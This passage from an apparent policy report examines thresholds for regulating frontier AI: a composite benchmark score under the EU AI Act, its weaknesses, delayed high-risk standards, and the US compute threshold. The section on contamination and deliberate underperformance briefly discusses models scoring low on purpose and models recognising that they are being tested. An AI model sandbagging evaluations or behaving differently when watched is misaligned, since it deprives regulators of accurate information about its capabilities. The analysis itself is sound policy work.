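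For their worked example, the authors ran 33 models on the first four benchmarks, without the agent tests. They subtracted the average result on each benchmark and divided by the spread of results, so that benchmarks with different scales became comparable. PCA then supplied the weights, which reduce to one formula:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G its result on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. An average model in the table scores 0, and a model with perfect results scores 4.90. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient because the models' results on it were closer together, which makes each percentage point count for more. After adjusting for spread, the four benchmarks have almost equal weight, from 23 to 26 per cent each.

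The cut-off is the score of a reference model. For illustration the authors chose OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Suppose a new model gets 70 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 50 on GPQA-diamond, 55 on MATH-level-5 and 90 on HumanEval:

2.60 × 0.70 + 3.27 × 0.50 + 2.30 × 0.55 + 1.98 × 0.90 − 5.25 ≈ 1.25

The model is above the cut-off and has high-impact capabilities. If it had scored 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond instead of 50, its overall score would be 0.93, which is below the cut-off. The difference is about 20 questions.

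The authors also offer a simpler version, in which the score is an average of the four results, weighted equally or as the regulator chooses. They think it would lose very little, and their table supports them because a plain average puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. A developer or a judge could also check an average without knowing any statistics, which is a good reason to prefer it in law.

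### Choosing the cut-off

PCA ranks models but doesn't determine how many of them count as "most advanced." With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. Neither is in their table, but an early version of o1 is, with a score of 2.79. Using that version as the reference would shrink the class from nine models to two, because only one other model scores at least as high.

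The proposal leaves this choice to the enforcement authority, which should weigh legal, policy and risk considerations. Levy and Perl recommend this division of labour. As a result, the score can't settle what Article 3(64) means. Under the proposal, an updated cut-off should separate the weakest of the most advanced models from the strongest of the rest, so officials must already have sorted the leading models into two groups. They can then use the formula to apply their judgement consistently to new models.

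Even so, the score would sometimes be a better test than training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above the AI Act's compute threshold but scores only 0.52, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with less than a fifth as many parameters, scores 1.11. If the Commission adopted the method with GPT-4o as the reference, Meta could use its score to rebut the presumption, and Alibaba's model would qualify on capability alone.

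To avoid running every benchmark on every model, the authors propose screening in three steps, with percentages that they call illustrative:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65 per cent is out.
2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40 and 45 per cent.
3. The developer runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the overall score.

Screening saves money but can exclude a model that the formula scores highly. A model with 64 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 70 on GPQA-diamond, 90 on MATH-level-5 and 95 on HumanEval would score 2.65, enough for third place in the table, but step one would exclude it. The wording of step two is also unclear about a model that misses only one of the two minimums, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 35.9 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45.2 on MATH-level-5.

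### How stable the scores are

The paper tests its method by disturbing the data and using Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changes. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 pairs have swapped order.

Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to each result gave a tau of 0.97, and errors twice as large gave 0.91. Dropping any one benchmark left tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and dropping two left it between 0.80 and 0.88. Calculating the weights from only three randomly chosen models still gave an average tau of 0.81. The paper concludes that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, but calls the tests preliminary.

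Those results support using the test to rank models, but they are less reassuring for a legal threshold. Most of the 528 pairs consist of models with clearly different capabilities, so tau stays high even if the order near the cut-off changes. Errors of 2.5 percentage points, the smallest in the tests, typically move a model's score by about 0.13. Mistral Large scored 0.94, only 0.05 below GPT-4o, so a rerun could easily put it in the class. Even rounding the coefficients to two decimal places gives GPT-4o a score of 0.98, which is below the cut-off that GPT-4o itself defines.

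Differences between evaluators are larger. GPT-4o scored 43.9 per cent on GPQA-diamond in the JRC table, but two versions of it scored 50.3 and 53.8 per cent on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, which used different prompts. Using those scores in the formula would raise the cut-off from 0.99 to 1.20 or 1.32. The model in the worked example, at 1.25, would qualify at a cut-off of 1.20 but not at 1.32. A regulator would therefore have to specify the exact version of the reference model and test every model in the same way.

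Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise this and propose a detailed protocol. It fixes the prompt style, the setting that controls randomness and the number of runs for the four question-and-answer benchmarks. They also suggest that the regulator supply ready-made software.

The paper's table shows why it would be needed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its text limit before giving an answer. It scored 49.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against 83.2 per cent in Vals AI's test. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, at 73.3 per cent on MATH-level-5, slightly above the early version of o1. That score may be one of the paper's statistical estimates for missing results. The paper presents the table as a proof of concept with known failures, so these errors don't discredit the method, but an official who relied on this run would have missed a highly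 capable model.

### Saturation and the six-monthly update

Under the proposal, a benchmark is saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, usually 100 per cent. The proposal already suggested in May 2025 that HumanEval might no longer separate the leading models. By 2026, leaderboards from the independent evaluator Vals AI and the benchmark-tracking site CodeSOTA raised the same doubt about all four benchmarks in the formula. Vals AI's *MATH 500* is only a stand-in for MATH-level-5, because its 500 problems are sampled from all levels.

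| Benchmark | Source of results | Best three results in 2026 (%) | Saturated under the one-point rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Vals AI, September | 92.4, 91.6, 91.5 | No |
| GPQA-diamond | Vals AI, September | 95.5, 95.2, 94.7 | No |
| MATH-500 | Vals AI, January | 96.4, 96.2, 96.0 | No |
| HumanEval | CodeSOTA | Several models near 99 | Probably |

At most one of the four benchmarks fails the rule, but Vals AI has stopped running the other three on new models because it considers them saturated. Vals AI has the better case, because GPQA-diamond can no longer reliably rank the ten best models Vals AI has tested, even though none is within one point of the ceiling. Their scores are within 2.3 percentage points of each other, or fewer than five questions. Claude Fable 5, in tenth place, has an error margin of 1.9 points either way, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

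The composite score has the same problem. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each lead one of the two benchmarks, differ by only 0.03 points on the JRC score when MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond are combined. In the 2025 table, the top model and GPT-4o were 2.1 points apart.

The one-point rule fails partly because a benchmark can contain wrong or unanswerable questions, which put a perfect score out of reach. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for this. That would make the rule work, but the regulator would have to use discretion where the original rule needs only arithmetic. A rule that compared the gaps between leading models with the margin of error would need less judgement.

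A composite score can stay useful if its benchmarks change. Epoch AI's capability index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The index still can't separate models with similar scores. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro's uncertainty range, from 159 to 165, includes Claude Fable 5's score.

The proposal is to revise the benchmarks, cut-off and testing instructions every six months, with help from an expert group. The pace of progress justifies revising them this often. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to challenge models for years are saturated in months. If the Commission had fixed the cut-off at GPT-4o's level, most models on the market would now fall in the class, since the two versions of GPT-4o rank 119th and 123rd of the 138 models on Vals AI's GPQA-diamond leaderboard.

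EU procedure is slower. The Commission must first draft a delegated act under Article 51 of the AI Act and consult experts from the member states. Once it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object under Article 97, and either can extend that period by three more. If the Commission adopted new benchmarks in January, they would take effect between April and July, when the next revision would be due or nearly due. A delegated act could instead set the method and let officials update the benchmarks and the reference model by notice. That would be faster, but a developer could argue that the Act requires a delegated act for each change.

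Regular updates would also give ageing models a way out of the class, because they would drop below the cut-off as it rose.

### What the score measures

PCA finds what the chosen benchmarks have in common, but people have to interpret it. Hobbhahn and colleagues take it to be general capability, though they concede that nobody has fully demonstrated this. The common component accounts for 69 per cent of the variation in their results, so the score leaves out nearly a third, such as differences between a model that excels at code and one that excels at science. The component could also change as developers release new kinds of model, because PCA derives it from the models included.

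The experts support their approach with evidence from Salaudeen and Hardt that the ranking of machine-learning systems carries over from one benchmark to another. That evidence concerns image recognition. Even if it holds for language models, it shows only that benchmarks rank systems similarly, and they could do so while missing something that matters to the law.

Construct validity is therefore the main weakness. Bean and colleagues found evidence of it for only about half of the benchmarks they reviewed. The JRC study refers readers to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a critical review by Eriksson and colleagues, who include all three of the study's editors. The review lists weak construct validity, contaminated data and gaming among the problems with benchmarks.

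The formula uses exam questions, competition mathematics and programming problems. It doesn't test whether a model can work alone for hours, manipulate people or help somebody make a weapon. These gaps matter a great deal if the class is supposed to contain the models that could do the most harm, but less if Article 51 only requires comparing a model's general capabilities with those of the most advanced models, which the four benchmarks did reasonably well in early 2025. The authors warn that coding benchmarks would be useless for assessing biological capabilities, and that the score is only as general as the benchmarks and models used to produce it.

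### Contamination and deliberate underperformance

A developer can find out whether its model is in the class only if it can run the tests, so the experts want the questions to be public. But public questions get into training data, and a model that has seen the answers scores higher than its ability warrants. Vals AI raises this possibility for its mathematics benchmark, which has been public for years. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called that benchmark, one of the two agent tests in the proposed basket, "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a replacement.

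Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator keep some questions hidden and give developers access through an online interface. Hidden questions make contamination less likely, but they make it harder for a developer to predict its status. The regulator could use public questions for the developer's own assessment and hidden ones to check suspicious results. It would need a rule for cases where the two sets give different results.

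Contamination inflates scores, so it tends to bring too many models into the class. But a developer that wants to keep its model out has an incentive to lower the score. The model in the worked example would fall below the cut-off if it lost 0.26 points, which would take 16 more wrong answers on GPQA-diamond. The three-step screening makes staying out even easier, because a poor result on MMLU-Pro alone is enough.

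The authors distinguish under-elicitation from making the model itself worse at the tests. They have several replies:

- Companies advertise with these benchmarks, so a low score would damage their reputation.
- Developers should not be allowed to train on the test questions to raise or lower results, and statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose those who do.
- The detailed protocol leaves little room for under-elicitation on the question-and-answer tests.
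- If the regulator gets substantially better results with the methods that the developer claims to have used, the regulator's results count.

The regulator's power to override results is the strongest of these replies, but it requires access to the model and staff to run the tests. The argument from reputation is weaker than it looks, because a company could advertise a score obtained through elaborate prompting and submit a lower one obtained under the official protocol. The authors note that most of the best MMLU-Pro results came from such prompting, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and choosing the best of eight answers. They also accept that under-elicitation is easier in agent tests, where results depend on the tools and software around the model. Recent models also often recognise that they are being tested, which makes it harder to infer from a test how they would behave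 in ordinary use.

Safety filters can lower a model's score even when nobody is trying to cheat. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Vals AI passed the refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and reported a combined result of 93.2 per cent on GPQA-diamond. When it counted refusals as failures, the result was 55.6 per cent, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*. The difference amounts to 1.23 points on the JRC score, more than GPT-4o's entire score of 0.99.

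The proposed protocol has no rule for refusals. Since the Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies models, it would presumably want results from a model without its filters. Outside evaluators could not get such results for Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had not released the unfiltered version, Claude Mythos 5, to the public. The Commission would have to get access to Mythos 5 from Anthropic or rely on the company's figures.

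### Safety tests and user numbers

In another study in the JRC collection, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that a model below the frontier can still be dangerous if, for example, it readily helps with cyberattacks. He proposes two triggers for classification: high general capability, and harmful tendencies that show up in safety tests.

Every general-purpose model would first go through a low-cost screening with a set of capability benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored below the capability threshold and showed no warning signs would normally need no further testing. The others, along with any model meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would go on to tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological or chemical weapons.

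It isn't clear whether a model would have to meet both triggers. Vanschoren writes that classification should rest on a "combination" of them, but he also wants safety tests to catch models that are not among the most capable. Requiring both triggers would exclude those models. If either were enough, the class would include models without high-impact capabilities, although Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to such capabilities. The Commission might be able to designate these models under Annex XIII, but a developer would have grounds to object.

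Safety benchmarks are also less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren considers the tests for cybersecurity fairly advanced but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. He cites a survey of 144 safety datasets. Many cover only narrow topics, and some contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. AILuminate, a broader benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and measures how well a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal material. Many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time. A good result may reflect effective safeguards, so such a test is better suited to checking whether a developer has reduced the risk than to deciding whether its model belongs in the class.

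A model can also affect society because many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on politics may have little effect on each user, but the effects add up across millions of people. Röttger and colleagues think that such harms are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but are almost certainly happening already, and that a model need not be at the frontier to cause them.

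The experts define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for instance by typing a question into a chatbot. Somebody who reads an article the chatbot wrote doesn't count, because counting such readers would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model. Companies that offer access to models would report each month how many users sent each model more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up each model's figures across companies.

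The user count would be imperfect because one person may use the same model through two companies, and a single customer of a programming interface may run an app with thousands of users. The experts predict that double counting would be negligible, and they would require the app's operator to report its number of users. They reject surveys because few people know which version of a model they are using, and download counts because these don't show how many people use a model in a given month.

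Röttger and colleagues don't fix the number of users that would count as high reach, although they suggest it would probably be in the millions. Annex XIII gives a figure only for business users, and nobody publishes reliable counts of each model's individual users in the EU. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that monthly reporting begin several months before officials set the thresholds, so that officials can base them on real data. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

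## High-risk AI and radio equipment: EU rules postponed for lack of standards

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also depend on measurements that nobody had settled when lawmakers adopted the rules, but here standards bodies are responsible for supplying the measurements. They missed two deadlines, and a law postponing the rules took effect in July 2026, six days before most of them were due to apply. The EU had already postponed cybersecurity rules for radio equipment in 2023 for the same reason.

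Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on how capable it is. The class includes the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and identifying people by their faces. It also includes AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts, if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. A developer can usually tell without testing whether its system is high-risk. Measurement becomes a problem later, when the developer has to show that the system is good enough.

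### Essential requirements and standards

Under the New Approach, which the EU adopted in 1985, a product law states only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks one or more of three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, for a standard. Their experts draft it while Commission officials observe. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

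A product that follows a cited standard is given a presumption of conformity, and the burden of disproving compliance then falls on public authorities, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Without a cited standard, a firm must show for itself that it complies, which is manageable when the requirement is concrete but much harder when it depends on a word like "appropriate".

The AI Act uses the same method. *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements. A standard on record keeping therefore gives a developer no protection in a dispute about accuracy. The Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking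 that a system complies).

### What counts as "appropriate" accuracy

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It contains no metric, test or pass mark. The Commission must "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", but the article sets no deadline and doesn't require the Commission to adopt any of them.

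Developers must declare their systems' accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. This is of limited help to buyers, because the choice of metric can decide which system looks better. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. One screening tool finds 80 of the suitable applicants but also lets through 90 unsuitable ones. It makes 110 mistakes, so it is 89 per cent accurate. A second tool rejects everybody. It makes 100 mistakes, so it is 90 per cent accurate, even though it finds none of the suitable applicants.

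A standard could address this by requiring developers to report the share of suitable applicants the tool finds and the share of unsuitable ones it lets through. Somebody would still have to decide how many suitable people a tool may reject. A miss rate that is reasonable for job applications would be intolerable for a device that looks for tumours, so a standard covering every high-risk use can hardly set a single number. Article 15 fixes the property to be measured but leaves open how to measure it and what score is required. Standards bodies are well placed to supply the method, but if they leave the required score to developers, each will set its own.

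Robustness is no easier. One paragraph of Article 15 requires an appropriate level of it, while another requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The second standard sounds stricter, since a developer can nearly always make a system more resilient by spending more. The robustness and accuracy requirements can also conflict. For example, training an image classifier to withstand manipulated pictures often makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examined such difficulties while the standards were still being prepared, hoping to reconcile the law's terms with those of machine-learning research.

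### The fallback that the Commission didn't use

Lawmakers foresaw that standards might be late or inadequate. Article 41, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 41* page, lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" by implementing act, after consulting an advisory forum and under a procedure that involves the member states. A system that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications.

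Two conditions must be met. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and the request must have failed in one of four ways: no body accepted it, the standards missed the deadline, they didn't comply with the request, or they didn't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must not contain a standard covering the requirements or be expected to publish one "within a reasonable period".

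The missed deadlines satisfied the first condition in 2025. The second is harder to apply, because the article doesn't define a reasonable period and a committee that is still drafting can always say its work is nearly finished. The Commission could probably have argued either way, but it didn't try. It told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning common specifications "at this stage" and that it valued the consensus of industry and society behind a standard. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

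Common specifications are stricter than harmonised standards, which are voluntary. A developer that does not follow a common specification must justify that its own technical solution gives a result that is at least equivalent. This may help explain why industry would rather wait for a standard. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* describes common specifications as mandatory, which is slightly too strong because developers have this alternative.

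### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the committee began work on requirements that lawmakers were still negotiating. According to the European Parliament's research service, the first deadline was April 2025. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 to fit the final Act and extended the deadline to August, but the standards bodies missed that one too.

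The drafts had problems besides being late. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them against a checklist whose criteria include whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. They found fault with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

The committee also could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within organisations. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because its objective and its concept of risk differed from the Act's. The Joint Research Centre had advised that standards for the Act must prioritise risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

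The standards bodies adopted the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard covers quality management, meaning how a developer organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a broader suite of standards that isn't specific to any sector. EN 18286 helps a developer organise its testing but doesn't provide a measure of accuracy or robustness, and the standards on those subjects were still in development in October 2026.

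It is not entirely clear that following EN 18286, the standard for quality management systems, gives providers of high-risk systems a presumption of conformity. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III of the Act, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. The 2026 amendments refer to a presumption covering both sections, so officials and courts will probably read Article 40(1) as extending to Section 3, though a careful lawyer would still want the wording corrected.

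### Fixed dates instead of a readiness test

By the autumn of 2025, the high-risk rules were due to apply in less than a year and no standard was available. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. Once the Commission decided that enough support was in place, developers would have had six or twelve months to prepare, depending on the type of system. The proposal also set final dates on which the rules would apply even if the support was not ready.

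In May, Parliament and the Council reached a compromise that replaced the readiness test with fixed delays, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They chose the Commission's own final dates.

| Type of system | Original start | Commission's proposal | Date adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a decision that support was ready, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | 2 December 2027 |
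| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that decision, or 2 August 2028 if earlier | 2 August 2028 |

According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, the Council decided on 29 June, and the two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The research service's timeline instead dates its adoption by Parliament and the Council to 29 May. The official text is the better authority, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* confirms the June vote, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining.

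The preamble attributes the delay partly to the late standards and partly to member states, which had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules and the system for approving outside assessors. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs by more than they could justify. The rules might therefore have been postponed even if the standards had been ready on time.

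Under a readiness test, firms don't have to comply until the promised support is available or the final date arrives, but they can't plan. The developer of a recruitment tool might have learned only six months in advance when its duties began. The test also gives firms a reason to delay the standards. Many of the experts who draft them work for companies that the standards will bind, and each month of delay in the committee could postpone their employers' duties by a month. With a fixed date, a delay would instead leave those companies without a presumption of conformity when their duties begin.

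A fixed date creates this pressure only if firms believe it will hold. Lawmakers have already moved the date once because the standards were late, so a company might reasonably expect them to move it again. In the preamble, they ask the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time to avoid further delays, but they don't say what happens if the measures are late.

### The precedent of radio equipment

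The EU's Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 contains three essential requirements on cybersecurity. Equipment must not harm the network or misuse its resources, must protect personal data and privacy, and must have features that protect against fraud. These requirements had no effect until the Commission decided which equipment they covered, in Delegated Regulation 2022/30. The regulation applied the first requirement to equipment that can communicate over the internet. It applied the second to toys, childcare products, wearable devices and internet-connected equipment if they process personal data, and the third to internet-connected equipment that lets people transfer money. Manufacturers were to comply from 1 August 2024.

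The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in August 2022, with a deadline of 30 September 2023. When the work fell behind, the Commission moved the deadline to 30 June 2024 and, in Delegated Regulation 2023/2444, postponed the radio equipment rules by a year to 1 August 2025. It could postpone the rules itself because it had set the original date by delegated act. The AI Act's dates were in the statute, so only Parliament and the Council could change them, which took eight months.

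EN 18031-1, -2 and -3 came out in August 2024, one standard for each requirement. The Commission cited them at the end of January 2025, which gave manufacturers six months to use them before the rules applied. Without the postponement, manufacturers would have had no cited standard for the first six months under the new rules.

The Commission attached restrictions to the citation. All three standards allowed equipment whose user could choose not to set a password, but the Commission refused to extend the presumption to such equipment. It also withheld the presumption from toys and childcare products whose access controls did not ensure that parents or guardians were in control. And it did not accept the standard's criteria for secure software updates as sufficient for equipment that handles money.

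Such a restriction affects how manufacturers can show that their products comply. Under the directive, a manufacturer that fully applies cited standards can check its own product and declare that it complies. If no cited standard exists, or the manufacturer applies one only in part, it must involve a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved. The notified body either examines the technical design or approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system. Both routes cost money and take time, particularly when many firms need an assessor before the same date.

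The maker of a baby monitor that parents could use without a password could pay a notified body to examine it. Or it could redesign the monitor so that parents had to set a password and, if the monitor met the rest of the standard, declare compliance itself. Many firms would find the redesign cheaper. The Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content of standards, but by limiting its citation of the standard, it gave manufacturers a strong reason to follow a rule that the drafters had not included.

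The radio equipment case supports a short postponement. The standards arrived, the new date was not moved again, and the Commission corrected the standards' weak points before they took effect. But the task was easier than the one facing JTC 21. A tester can see whether a camera requires a password, and the answer is the same in a nursery and an office. Nobody can determine the right level of accuracy for a recruitment tool by that kind of inspection.

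The AI Act would put some developers in a similar position to the radio manufacturers. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can do this only if the standards or common specifications it has applied also cover all the requirements in Section 2 of the Act. One missing standard, for instance on robustness, would be enough to rule this out. Developers of facial recognition and other biometric systems also need a notified body if they can't rely on standards. Most other Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, undergo only an internal check. Their developers wouldn't have to wait for an assessor, but would have to defend their own interpretation of "appropriate" if an authority challenged it.

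### Relief for firms and lost protection

The postponement spares developers the cost of building a compliance system around their own guesses and rebuilding it when the standards appear. Small firms gain most, because they are least able to pay lawyers and engineers to work out what a vague requirement means. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, also welcomed the delay.

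The people these systems judge must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's high-risk requirements to apply to Annex III systems, and a year longer for AI in regulated products. An applicant whom a recruitment tool wrongly rejects in 2027 can still rely on anti-discrimination and data protection law, but not on the Act's requirements for data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

The delay is permanent for some systems, because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus preamble, a developer that has lawfully sold a single unit can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. A developer that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore still sell it to new customers in 2031 if the design stays the same. Systems intended for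 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Each month of postponement increases the number of exempt systems. A developer can exploit the exemption by rushing one unit onto the market before the rules apply, then delaying the next redesign to stay exempt. The exemption will matter less for software that is rebuilt every few months, but it gives developers a reason to leave an old system unchanged even when an update would make it safer.

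*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the Omnibus from the opposite position, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly postponed the requirements. This criticism has force even for readers who don't find the Act excessive. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery to a separate regime, but it left "appropriate" accuracy undefined. If the standards bodies are struggling because engineering can't settle what Article 15 requires, extra time will not be enough.

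If developers of Annex III systems are to have the same six months as radio manufacturers between citation and the start of their duties, the Commission must cite the remaining standards by June 2027. The standards bodies would have to finish them by about March 2027 if citation took three months from adoption, as it did for EN 18286, or by about December 2026 if it took nearly six, as it did for the radio standards.

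### Private bodies and fundamental rights

Some critics object to regulating AI through technical standards, even if the standards are ready on time. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU had long used harmonised standards and the CE mark for product safety, but never to attest that a product respects fundamental rights. Ho-Dac (2023) found that neither the proposed Act nor the draft request to the standards bodies explained how AI standards should relate to those rights.

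Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, the recruitment tool can select 70 people for interview, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women meet the employer's criteria. If the tool applies the criteria without error, it selects those 50 men and 20 women. If it must select equal shares of both groups, it selects 35 of each, rejecting 15 men who meet the criteria and inviting 15 women who don't. The first result seems fairer if the criteria are sound, but the second may be fairer if they merely reflect an employer's old preference for men. An engineer can calculate both results, but choosing between them means deciding what equal treatment requires, which in Europe is normally a matter for legislators and courts.

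The committee's membership therefore matters more than it would for a standard on electrical plugs. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public couldn't find out whom its experts worked for. The Commission replied by citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But it admitted that it had no official statistics and that the committee's online platform listed only the national standards body that had appointed each expert. Counting independents also weakens the reply, because they may include consultants, who the complaint said need not disclose their clients.

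The Commission also defended industry's role, with good reason. Turning legal requirements into tests takes engineers who know the systems, and most of them work for companies. Consumer groups and trade unions also take part, with some EU funding, and anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry. But the Commission acknowledged that these groups struggle with the length and cost of the process.

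Secrecy is harder to defend. The EU's Court of Justice has held that cited harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission reads this as applying only once a standard is cited, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential while the committee makes its choices. Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after citation, but by then firms may have designed products around it. The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). That clears the Commission's conduct, but it is for lawmakers to decide whether a private committee should make such choices.

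Lawmakers could keep the method but divide the work as Levy and Perl recommend. Standards bodies would specify how to measure error rates and differences between groups, and a public authority would choose the measure and the tolerable error for each use. Those decisions could go in the Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which the Act already provides for. The guidelines would not bind a court or create a presumption of conformity. To create that presumption, the Commission would have to use common specifications, which it has so far avoided.

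## The American compute threshold: from an executive order to state laws

The main American threshold for frontier AI is 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, ten times the EU's figure. It was first set provisionally in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had settled on a replacement threshold. Lawmakers in California and New York have since written the same number into statutes, which set no expiry date for it.

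### A stopgap in an executive order

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government how they were training, securing and testing "dual-use foundation models". It defined these models partly by a capability threshold but named no test for it. A model met the threshold if it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping a non-expert design a biological weapon, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so.

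Instead, the Commerce Department was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until it did, companies had to report:

- any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

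The order didn't explain these figures, but a cluster at its threshold, running at full speed, would reach the general-model threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

The lower American threshold for biological models covered a kind of model that the EU's rules largely leave out. ESM3, the protein model trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, was at ten times that threshold but is not general-purpose by the European Commission's indicator.

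The department's Bureau of Industry and Security took ten months to propose permanent conditions to replace the interim ones. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for the following six months. The thresholds, as summarised in Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, were 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a model and 10<sup>20</sup> per second for a cluster. The bureau proposed raising the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the separate figure for biology, but otherwise keeping the interim conditions.

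They had not adopted a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### California's two bills

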